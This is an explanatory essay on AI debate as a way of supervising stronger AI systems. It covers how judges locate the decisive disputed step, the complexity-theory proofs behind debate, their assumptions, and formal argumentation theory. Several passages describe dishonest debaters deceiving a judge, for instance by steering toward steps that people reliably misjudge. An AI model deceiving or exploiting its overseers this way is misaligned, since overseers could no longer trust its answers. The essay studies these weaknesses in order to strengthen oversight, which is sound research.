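# Judging AI debate transcripts: how human judges locate the decisive point of dispute

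## What a judge of an AI debate has to decide

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who knows less about the question than either debater, reads the transcript and picks a winner. Training on the verdict then makes the systems more likely to argue the way the winner did. In the original proposal the judge is a person, but many later experiments use a weaker language model, called an "LLM judge".

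Debate is one answer to the problem of scalable oversight. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can no longer judge it efficiently. It gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run. If developers train the model on those people's ratings, the raters' systematic mistakes go into the training.

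In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at debate by asking what a supervisor can still do as tasks get harder. For an easy task, such as picking up a block with a robot arm, a person can demonstrate the behaviour. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but people can recognise a good one. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point them out, but the person then has to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, and the allegation may itself be flawed. Debate continues this exchange until the person has enough information to decide.

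Debate remains a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. But the experiments have advanced considerably since 2018. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on debates about mathematics problems, using a weaker LLM judge to assign the rewards.

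### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

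The judge needs to be told what winning means, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, the system can answer without a debate, so the judge influences its answers only through what it learned in training.

These rules don't force either debater to lie. Both may give the same answer, and the hope is that they will if it is true. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one instead, and later papers call them the "honest" and "dishonest" debaters. They do this because if an honest debater can beat every possible liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win would learn to be honest.

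The proposal rests on the claim that telling a lie in this game is harder than refuting one. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, the point where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They do not claim to have proved this for human judges, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in a given setting. Later work relies heavily on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument for a system's safety on four claims, one of which is that good performance in the debate game implies a mostly honest system. That implication fails if judges reward something other than honesty.

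Lying seems harder than telling the truth because a lie has to fit everything around it. In a game that OpenAI staff played informally, two players can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to maintain that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of so thin a rectangle. Each reply commits Bob to a further claim about a smaller area, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal. The honest player usually won. This is weak evidence about AI debaters, however, because they might not share a human liar's difficulty in inventing details quickly. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that this difficulty would let a judge ruin the game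 by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible.

### One line through a tree of arguments

A debate covers only a small part of the possible arguments about a question. If each turn offered only ten sensible replies, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways, and the judge reads one. The reason an answer is correct may lie in the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is far too large to show anyone.

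The argument for reading a single line of a debate is that the debaters chose it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better. A strong debater could have steered towards another line, so if they lost on this one, the others were probably no better. Results in complexity theory make this precise for an idealised judge who never errs. The inference requires debaters of roughly equal strength, because otherwise the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. The debaters also have to be good at predicting which lines will win, and Irving and Askell expect the quality of answers to fall where they are not.

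Keeping to one line also requires an unusual rule about refutation. In competitive debating, judges penalize a speaker who leaves some of the opponent's arguments unanswered. In the debate game, a debater need only show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. This lets the honest debater pick the weakest point and confine the debate to it. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could make ten bad points, the honest debater would have to answer all ten, and each answer would draw further objections, so the transcript would branch back out into the tree.

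Judges may not find this rule natural. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Bob has lost under the rule, but Irving and colleagues concede that the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing point, and they suggest giving judges explicit instructions. I think the logic, at least as stated in the proposal, has a deeper problem with arguments that are not chains.

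Refuting one premise defeats a conclusion that needs all of its premises, but it leaves most of the support intact when the conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence that add up. For the second kind of argument, the proposal is that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before trusting this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

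### A proof thousands of pages long

The most demanding example in the 2018 paper is a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. According to Alice the proof fails, and it first goes wrong on page 1729, at Lemma 23.8. Bob answers that this lemma is a trivial consequence of Theorem 14.2, given Definition 17.6. The judge does not know what most of the words in these lemmas and definitions mean. So the debaters carry on until they have reduced their disagreement to a single inference, which might look like this:

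1. The free functor from sets to groups is a forgetful functor's left adjoint.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice and Bob both accept the first three statements, but Alice says the fourth is false. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is (roughly, a mapping from one kind of mathematical structure to another) can still see that Alice must be wrong and Bob wins, because the fourth statement follows from the first three whatever the terms mean. To check this, the judge can replace "free functor" with "relic", "forgetful functor" with "king" and "left adjoint" with "left shoe". If the relic is a king's left shoe, there has been only one king, and a king has only one left shoe, then there is only one relic.

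The judge has checked only that statement 4 follows from the other three. A mathematician would want to qualify statements 2 and 3, since there are many forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism (that is, any two of them have the same structure). The judge has no way of knowing this and relies on the debaters to object to any premise that matters, so the judge will accept a false premise if neither debater disputes it.

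Alice has to name the *first* flaw because otherwise she could keep retreating. Suppose she said only that Lemma 23.8 was wrong. When Bob derived it from Theorem 14.2, she could say that Theorem 14.2 was wrong too, and when he defended that, she could move to whatever it depended on, until the debate ran out of turns with nothing settled. By calling Lemma 23.8 the first mistake, she accepts everything before it, including Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6, and Bob may use all of it against her. Naming the first flaw also directs the judge to a step that contains an error. A later lemma can be false merely because it relies on an earlier false one, in which case the step leading to it may be valid and a judge who inspected that step would find nothing wrong. At the first flaw, everything the step relies on is correct but its conclusion is not, so the error has to be in the step itself.

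The one experiment in the 2018 paper suggests how much such commitments can matter, although its judge was a simple image classifier, not a person. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of games if any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance.

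An Anthropic researcher working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at about 60,000 pages. The proof came as millions of lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody needed a debate to confirm it. Debate is for the many questions where no such checker exists and somebody has to decide whether a step holds.

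Irving and colleagues expected their functor example to leave readers uneasy about whether people are any good at checking logical statements full of words they do not understand. Readers might also wonder whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, without the other debater noticing. Irving and colleagues also worried about a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time.

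### Picking the winner, finding the decisive point, checking it

In the functor example, the judge has very little left to do because the debaters have narrowed the dispute to the decisive point, the claim or inference whose correctness determines the right verdict. A real transcript may contain a dozen disputed claims, most of which do not affect the right verdict. Its judge then has three tasks, which discussions of debate often treat as one: picking the right winner, finding the decisive point, and checking that point correctly.

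A judge who missed the decisive point of a debate may still pick the right winner by luck, because the honest debater happened to write better, or because the judge already believed that answer. An amateur can easily see who won a game of Go, as Irving and colleagues observe, but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game on record. This does no harm in Go, where the rules fix the score, but a debate has no score apart from the judge's opinion.

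The debaters are supposed to find the decisive point for the judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, compares debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and describes disputes that narrow until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly. The same division of labour appears outside debate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) uses one AI component to propose errors in a solution and another to validate them, based on the intuition that verifying a specific error can be easier than discovering one.

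Judging can go wrong for mundane reasons. Irving and Askell tried an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson judge present while the debaters wrote the transcript. The judge picked the dishonest debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the misunderstanding, though it would have been easy to do. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

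OpenAI acknowledged from the start that people might judge badly even after the debaters had narrowed the dispute to the simplest facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, similarly argue that pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers some direct evidence from LLM judges. It compared five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. It made no difference in the other two, where the judge's rate of verification fell by tens of percentage points once a critic was added to the transcript.

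Most experiments measure only whether the judge picked the right winner. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, and their primary outcome was which suspect each person chose. The LLM judge of Kenton and colleagues ruled on whether a solution's final answer was correct, not on its reasoning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems isolate the "crux" of their disagreement (a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion), but they also scored their method by how often the judge's final answer was right.

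Judges' overall accuracy doesn't show how many of them found the decisive point. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time after. Suppose that a share *f* of the readers found the decisive point, checked it correctly and therefore chose correctly, while the rest chose correctly with probability *g*. Overall accuracy is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*g*. If the rest guessed at random, *g* is 50% and *f* is about 15%. If they did no better than people did before the debate, *g* is 41.3% and *f* is about 28%. If the debate moved everyone by tone or general plausibility alone, *g* is 57.6% and *f* is zero.

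## Proofs that a dispute can be narrowed to one checkable step

Proofs from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, give some support to the hope that debaters will find the decisive point for the judge. The proofs replace the human judge with an algorithm that can do only a limited amount of work. They show that when one debater gives a false answer, the other can always lead the judge to a false step small enough to check.

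### Halving a false total

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Alice states a total, then splits the range in half and states how many primes each half contains. If the two counts don't add up to her total, the judge notices and she loses. If they add up but her total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong, because two correct counts would give the correct total. Bob says which count is wrong, Alice splits that half, and they continue until the range contains a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

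Suppose Alice claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. There are only 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), so she has to put an extra prime somewhere. If she reports the upper half truthfully, she must claim 5 primes up to 10, where there are 4. The debate might then go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, 4 above |
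| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, 2 above |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 8, 1 above |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, or overstated one half by two and understated the other by one. But her errors in the two halves add up to her error in the whole, so they can't both be zero. If she had told the truth from the start, all her counts would have been correct and Bob could not have won, whichever halves he chose.

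The debate stays short even when the range is huge. A range of about a billion numbers takes 30 splits, so the judge does 30 additions and one primality test instead of counting the primes. By comparison, the running time of the fastest exact counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite grows exponentially with the number of digits in the limit.

Halving also works on a long computation. Alice gives the state of the computer at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only if each step has just one correct outcome. If the process involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes. She could report a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads, and Bob could not point to any one toss as impossible. They also doubt that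 halving gives the right result for every way of combining evidence. It works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but many arguments do not combine their parts by addition.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort problems by how quickly the work grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm runs in "polynomial time" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. Three classes of problem matter here:

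- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to find.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one, since the computer can test the numbers one at a time and remember only the running count. Perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves is another.

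PSPACE contains both P and NP, and complexity theorists believe that it is much larger than either.

Irving and colleagues match these classes to forms of supervision. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P. If one AI system supplies evidence for the judge to check, they can get as far as NP. A second system that replies to the first takes them further. Write *H* for the judge's algorithm and *q* for the question. Alice wins a debate of two statements if

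∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is a statement *x* she can make such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge decides for her. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues write this as DEBATE = PSPACE.

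Halving lets a polynomially long debate settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer with *s* bits of memory can be in at most about 2^*s* different states. If it returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so any computation that finishes does so within about 2^*s* steps. Debaters can halve 2^*s* steps down to one in about *s* rounds, and each state they mention is only about *s* bits long. If *s* is polynomial in the size of the problem, the debate's length is too, even when the computation takes exponentially many steps. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins any such debate by going through the possible lines of argument one at a time, with only enough memory for the current one.

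Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, proved that an even weaker judge, with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, can decide debates about any problem in P with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Parts of this theory are much older than AI debate.

Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in the class. Their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so even the honest debater may need exponential computation to win.

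### Debates that an honest debater can afford

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. They model a task as a computation of *T* steps, some of which require a human judgement. One example is drafting a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but having experts read every draft in full is too expensive.

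These proofs treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that one can ask a person a question and get an answer, but can't write down the rule the person follows. This is a reason to use two debaters rather than question a single AI system. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a judge who questions one system can settle the same problems as a judge of debates. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the theorem needs an exact mathematical description of the computation and fails when the computation consults a black box. The debate result still holds because the judge can ask a person about the one disputed step.

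In the simplest protocol of the 2023 paper, Alice and Bob halve the computation as before. In another, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob gives the location of one mistake, and the judge checks only that location. Here the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps, barely more than the task itself takes, and the judge asks for a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore proved, for this kind of task, the claim the 2018 proposal relied on, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

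The 2023 paper also covers questions that people do not always answer the same way. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to state the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in that study, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. When a step depends on chance, each debater contributes a random number so that Alice cannot choose the outcome.

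This version requires that small changes in human judgements do not add up to a large change in the result. A constant *K* measures this sensitivity. If the probability of every human judgement shifted by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer would shift by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements needed then grows with *K*², not with the length of the task.

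The theorem fixes the number of human answers the judge needs, but that number can still be very large. When *K* = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to detect a discrepancy of 1/600 between Alice's probability and the share of people who agree. Its formula gives roughly 20 million as the number of answers to collect about the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in proofs of this kind, and a practical version would presumably require less precision.

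It also applies only to tasks whose steps Alice can write out in a form that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. A powerful AI system might reach a correct answer in a way that can't be written out like this.

### How few bits the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the "debate query complexity" of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict, under the best possible debate rules. The judge can read bits from both the question and the transcript, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones. Unread bits don't count, so the transcript can be extremely long.

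Their main protocol works on a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is. Suppose the circuit has *s* gates, Alice says its final output is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate. He picks a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs or, if Alice has written 1 for the final output, he picks the final gate.
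3. The judge reads Bob's number, the value that Alice gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the value does not follow from the inputs, or if he picked the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits. The judge reads those bits, plus one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, for a total of log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

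The right debater can win whichever output is true. If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate. Each value follows from its inputs and the final one is 0, so Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1 and Alice writes 1 for the final gate, Bob picks that gate and wins. If she writes 0 for it, at least one gate has a value that does not follow from its inputs. Alice can't change the question's own bits, so if every value followed from its inputs, every value would be correct and the last would be 1. Bob picks a faulty gate and wins.

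A false value in a circuit is decisive only if it doesn't follow from the values claimed for that gate's inputs. In a circuit with three gates, gate 1 is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 1, gate 2 is an AND gate with inputs 0 and 1, and gate 3 is an OR gate that takes their outputs. The true outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Alice writes 0, 0 and 0. Her value for gate 3 is false, but a judge who inspected gate 3 would find nothing wrong, since 0 OR 0 is 0. The decisive point is gate 1, where she claims that 1 AND 1 is 0. The same problem is one reason Alice had to name the first flaw in the long proof.

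The judge reads 10 + 3 = 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, so making the circuit about a thousand times larger adds only ten bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol closer to halving, in which the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads every choice, so the amount of reading grows with the circuit's depth, the length of its longest chain of gates. For a circuit with about a million gates and a depth of 1,024, the judge reads up to 1,025 bits, compared with 23 when Alice writes everything out and Bob points. When an argument is a long chain, pointing gives the judge much less to read, but Alice has to write a far longer transcript.

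The 2026 paper uses "cross-examination" to mean pointing to an error, whereas in most work on debate it means questioning a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate.

Pointing also works on the judge's own reasoning. Take any debate with a polynomial-time judge, and turn the judge's procedure into a circuit. Alice writes out every step that the judge would have taken, Bob points to one mistake, and a new judge checks only that. If the circuit has *n*^*c* gates for a question of *n* bits, the new judge reads *c* log₂(*n*) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that

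PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

Here DQC(*f*) is the debate query complexity of a problem *f*, and O(log *n*) means at most some constant multiple of log *n*. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomially long piece of advice, which can depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. So if a polynomially long debate can settle a problem, a judge can settle it by reading a logarithmic number of bits.

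The converse also holds. If a judge reads only *c* log₂(*n*) bits, there are at most about *n*^*c* places the judge could look, counting every value those bits could take. The debaters can therefore drop the rounds that the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The judge's procedure also fits in a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice.

If the answer can depend on any of the question's *n* bits, a protocol needs at least log₂(*n*) bits, because the judge must be able to look at any of the *n* places and choosing among them takes that many. For a million-bit question that is about 20, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that about 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is. Their theorem doesn't quite support this, because it allows a constant multiple of log *n*. If the circuit for such a question had a trillion gates, their protocol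 would use 43 bits. That is still very few, and the assumptions behind the result matter more than this roughly twofold difference.

### What the proofs assume

Bob has to know where the error is. In the prime-counting debate, he can tell which half's count is wrong only if he knows the correct count. If he guessed, and Alice always put her whole error into one half, he would follow the error through 30 splits about once in a billion debates. The 2018 and 2026 proofs avoid this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the 2023 model, Bob can find the error by running the computation himself and comparing it with Alice's.

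In other cases, finding a flawed sub-claim may take far more computation than inventing it (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposes a protocol in which Bob picks a sub-claim at random, which works when the conclusion does not depend too heavily on any small group of sub-claims. When neither debater can find the flaw, the honest one may have nothing to point to, and researchers have designed other protocols for that situation, such as prover-estimator debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) raises the further objection that a debater may never find a winning strategy during training, even if one exists.

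The judge must also be right about the step that the debaters select. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal proofs about debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. This remains true when the judgements vary. If three quarters of people see a flaw in a sound caffeine study, the correct number for Alice to state is 3/4. Debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in slides about their 2023 paper, leave this problem of bias for future work.

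A judge who checks only one step can still often be wrong, because a debater chooses the step. Suppose people reliably misjudge one step in 10,000, and Alice has written out a correct computation of a million steps. The judge would misjudge about 100 of those steps, and a dishonest Bob needs only one. A judge who is right about 99.99% of steps could therefore reach the wrong verdict in every debate of this length if the dishonest debater knows the judge's weaknesses. I think this is the most serious gap between the proofs and debates with human judges, because training rewards debaters for finding those steps.

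Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes in training. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts on a series of questions. They construct problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the supposedly correct answer after each guess, and if *k* of those answers are wrong, they add only about *k* mistakes and some smaller terms. These are worst cases, and Lechner and colleagues do not show that real debates behave this way.

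Every step in the proofs has a fixed meaning. "Prime" means the same thing in the first round as in the last, and a gate's value is either 0 or 1. In ordinary language, a debater can use a word in one sense to state a claim and in another to defend it, as happened in later trial debates at OpenAI. The error may then lie in the change of meaning between two steps that are each true as the debater meant them.

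The last assumption is that bits are a good measure of human effort. Twenty-three bits is about as much data as three letters of ordinary text, but this count leaves out what the judge must already know. In the circuit protocol, the judge knows how the whole circuit is wired, including the type of gate Bob has named and where its inputs come from. For a proof thousands of pages long, an equivalent judge would already know what every lemma was about. That judge could read "Lemma 23.8" in a moment, but a newcomer might need months to understand the lemma.

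The chance of a human mistake also depends on how many checks the judge makes and how hard they are. The prime-counting debate over a billion numbers needs 31 checks. A judge who got each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of them right in only about 73% of debates. Zhang and colleagues built a model of the trade-off between the number and difficulty of checks for a person who questions a single AI system. In their model, the person's reliability on each check depends on effort, expertise and cognitive load, and fatigue limits the number of checks. Each extra check can catch a false claim, but it can also lead the person to reject a true one by mistake. They prove that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check with the same total effort, provided that splitting the work makes each check sufficiently easier. Their simulations used only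 language models, so experiments are needed to find out whether splitting the work makes checks sufficiently easier for human judges.

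## Formal argumentation: minimal arguments and defeat

The judge of an ordinary transcript has to work out from prose which claims depend on which, while in a sum or a circuit these dependencies are easy to see. Formal argumentation, a field on the border between logic and artificial intelligence, has exact definitions of an argument and of a successful attack on one, and methods for finding which arguments remain undefeated at the end of a dispute.

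### The premises an argument needs

Besnard and Hunter (2008), in *Logical Argumentation*, define an argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where Φ is a set of premises and α is a claim. The pair has to meet three conditions:

1. The premises do not contradict one another.
2. The claim follows from the premises by classical logic.
3. The claim does not follow from any smaller part of the premises.

The first condition is needed because anything follows from a contradiction. Besnard and Hunter give two statements about a disputed visit to Saint-Malo that look harmless but are inconsistent, so they imply that the speaker is the Pope. The third condition excludes irrelevant premises. For example, an argument that someone must quit their job can use the premises that they are retiring and that they must quit if they retire, but not the premise that they like paprika.

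Suppose Alice offers four premises for a claim *c*:

- *a*
- if *a* then *b*
- if *b* then *c*
- *d*

The first three premises entail *c*, and all three are needed. Without *a*, both conditionals could hold while *a*, *b* and *c* were all false. Without "if *a* then *b*", *a* could be true and the other two false. Without "if *b* then *c*", *a* and *b* could be true and *c* false. The fourth premise is unnecessary because *c* follows without it. Alice's argument in Besnard and Hunter's sense is therefore ⟨{*a*, *a* → *b*, *b* → *c*}, *c*⟩.

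Besnard and Hunter do not discuss AI debate, but their definition suggests a test for its judges. When a debater attacks a premise, the judge can ask whether the claim would still follow without it. The claim *c* still follows if Bob refutes *d*, but this argument for *c* fails if he refutes any of the other three premises. He doesn't have to say which premise is false. Besnard and Hunter call an argument a "defeater" if its claim contradicts some of the other argument's premises taken together, so Bob need only show that *a* and "if *a* then *b*" cannot both be true.

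Bob has not shown that *c* is false. If Alice can also derive *c* from *e* and "if *e* then *c*", he has to refute one of those premises too.

Debaters also leave premises out. Besnard and Hunter's example is the argument that Chemnitz can't host the Summer Olympics because it is a small city and only a major city can host them. The conclusion follows only with the unstated premise that a small city is not a major city. That premise is trivial, but a dishonest debater could leave out the one premise that is false, and a judge who tested only the stated premises would miss it.

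Many everyday arguments make their claims likely but do not entail them. In his course reader, *Computational Argumentation* (2025), Prakken explains that the third condition does not suit these "defeasible" arguments, because extra information can make them stronger. For example, "observations made in ideal circumstances are usually correct" is a better reason to trust an observation than "observations are usually correct". If Bob shows that the circumstances were not ideal, the weaker argument remains. The simple test then no longer settles whether his objection matters, because that depends on how strong the opposing arguments are.

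### Attacking the premise, the conclusion or the link

A defeasible argument is open to more kinds of attack than a deductive one. Suppose Alice says that a painting dates from after 1700 because its sky contains Prussian blue, a pigment that nobody made before then. Bob has at least three possible replies:

- The laboratory misidentified the pigment. This attacks a premise, which Prakken calls *undermining*.
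- The painting carries the date 1652. This supports an opposite conclusion, which he calls *rebutting*.
- A restorer repainted the sky in 1890. Bob now accepts that the sky contains Prussian blue but denies that this shows the painting's age. He attacks the link between premise and conclusion, and the usual name for this, *undercutting*, goes back to the philosopher John Pollock.

Only undermining works against a deductive argument, since true premises guarantee its conclusion. Besnard and Hunter deal only with deductive arguments, so all their counterarguments target premises. Confusingly, they call some of these "undercuts".

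A judge who checks a transcript one statement at a time can miss an undercutting attack. After Bob's third reply, Alice's argument may fail even if all its premises are true. The judge also has to check the inference, just as the judge of the circuit had to check the gate as well as its output.

An attack can also fail because the argument it targets is stronger. Prakken describes this rule in ASPIC+, a framework for structured arguments that he helped develop. An undermining or rebutting attack becomes a *defeat* unless the part it attacks is stronger than the attacker. Two equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions therefore defeat each other. An undercut succeeds regardless of the arguments' relative strength, because it points to an exception to the reasoning it attacks.

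ASPIC+ leaves the user to decide which arguments are stronger, and the method of comparison can reverse the outcome. In one of Prakken's examples, a professor snores in the university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may exclude people who misbehave, but it may not exclude professors. Suppose the rule about excluding people who misbehave is the strongest, the rule protecting professors comes next, and the rule about snoring is the weakest, and that the snoring is less certain than the professorship. The library may then exclude the professor if the user compares only the last rule in each argument, but not if the user compares the weakest parts of each.

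Prakken reports arguments for judging legal and moral reasoning by its last rule and factual reasoning by its weakest part, since doubt about an early factual step should carry through to the conclusion. For example, a person born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots tend to like whisky, but each step adds doubt to the conclusion that this person likes whisky. This suggests, though Prakken does not say so, that the judge of a factual AI debate should not overlook a weak early step because the final step is strong.

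Besnard and Hunter keep preferences out of their basic framework. They argue that ranking sources by reliability replaces the problem of conflicting information with the problem of finding and justifying a ranking. They did not write about AI debate, but the objection seems especially serious there, because a judge who already knew which of two expert arguments was stronger would need the debaters much less.

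### Which arguments are left standing

Defeat relates two arguments at a time, and an argument that defeats another may be defeated by a third. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a general method for resolving a network of these conflicts. His framework is a pair (*A*, *D*), where *A* is a set of arguments and *D* records which of them defeat which. It leaves out everything else, including the arguments' content.

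A set *S* *defends* an argument if, for everything that defeats the argument, *S* contains something that defeats the defeater. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*. With a finite number of arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying *F* until nothing changes:

∅, *F*(∅), *F*(*F*(∅)), …

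The first application picks out the arguments that nothing defeats. Each later one adds whatever the current set defends.

An invented transcript about the painting shows the procedure at work.

| No. | Debater | Argument | Defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | The sky contains Prussian blue, so the painting dates from after 1700. | 5 |
| 2 | Bob | A restorer repainted the sky in 1890, so its pigment does not date the painting. | 1 |
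| 3 | Alice | The restorer's invoice lists only work on the frame, so the restorer did not repaint the sky. | 2 |
| 4 | Bob | The restorer sent a second invoice that month, so the first does not list all the work. | 3 |
| 5 | Bob | The signature carries the date 1652, so the painting dates from 1652. | 1 |
| 6 | Alice | The signature lies on top of the varnish, so its date is not evidence of when the artist painted the picture. | 5 |

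Arguments 2, 4 and 6 are undercuts, so they succeed however strong the arguments are. Argument 3 attacks a premise of argument 2, and the table assumes that the judge trusts an invoice more than Bob's bare assertion. Arguments 1 and 5 support opposite conclusions, and the table treats them as equally strong.

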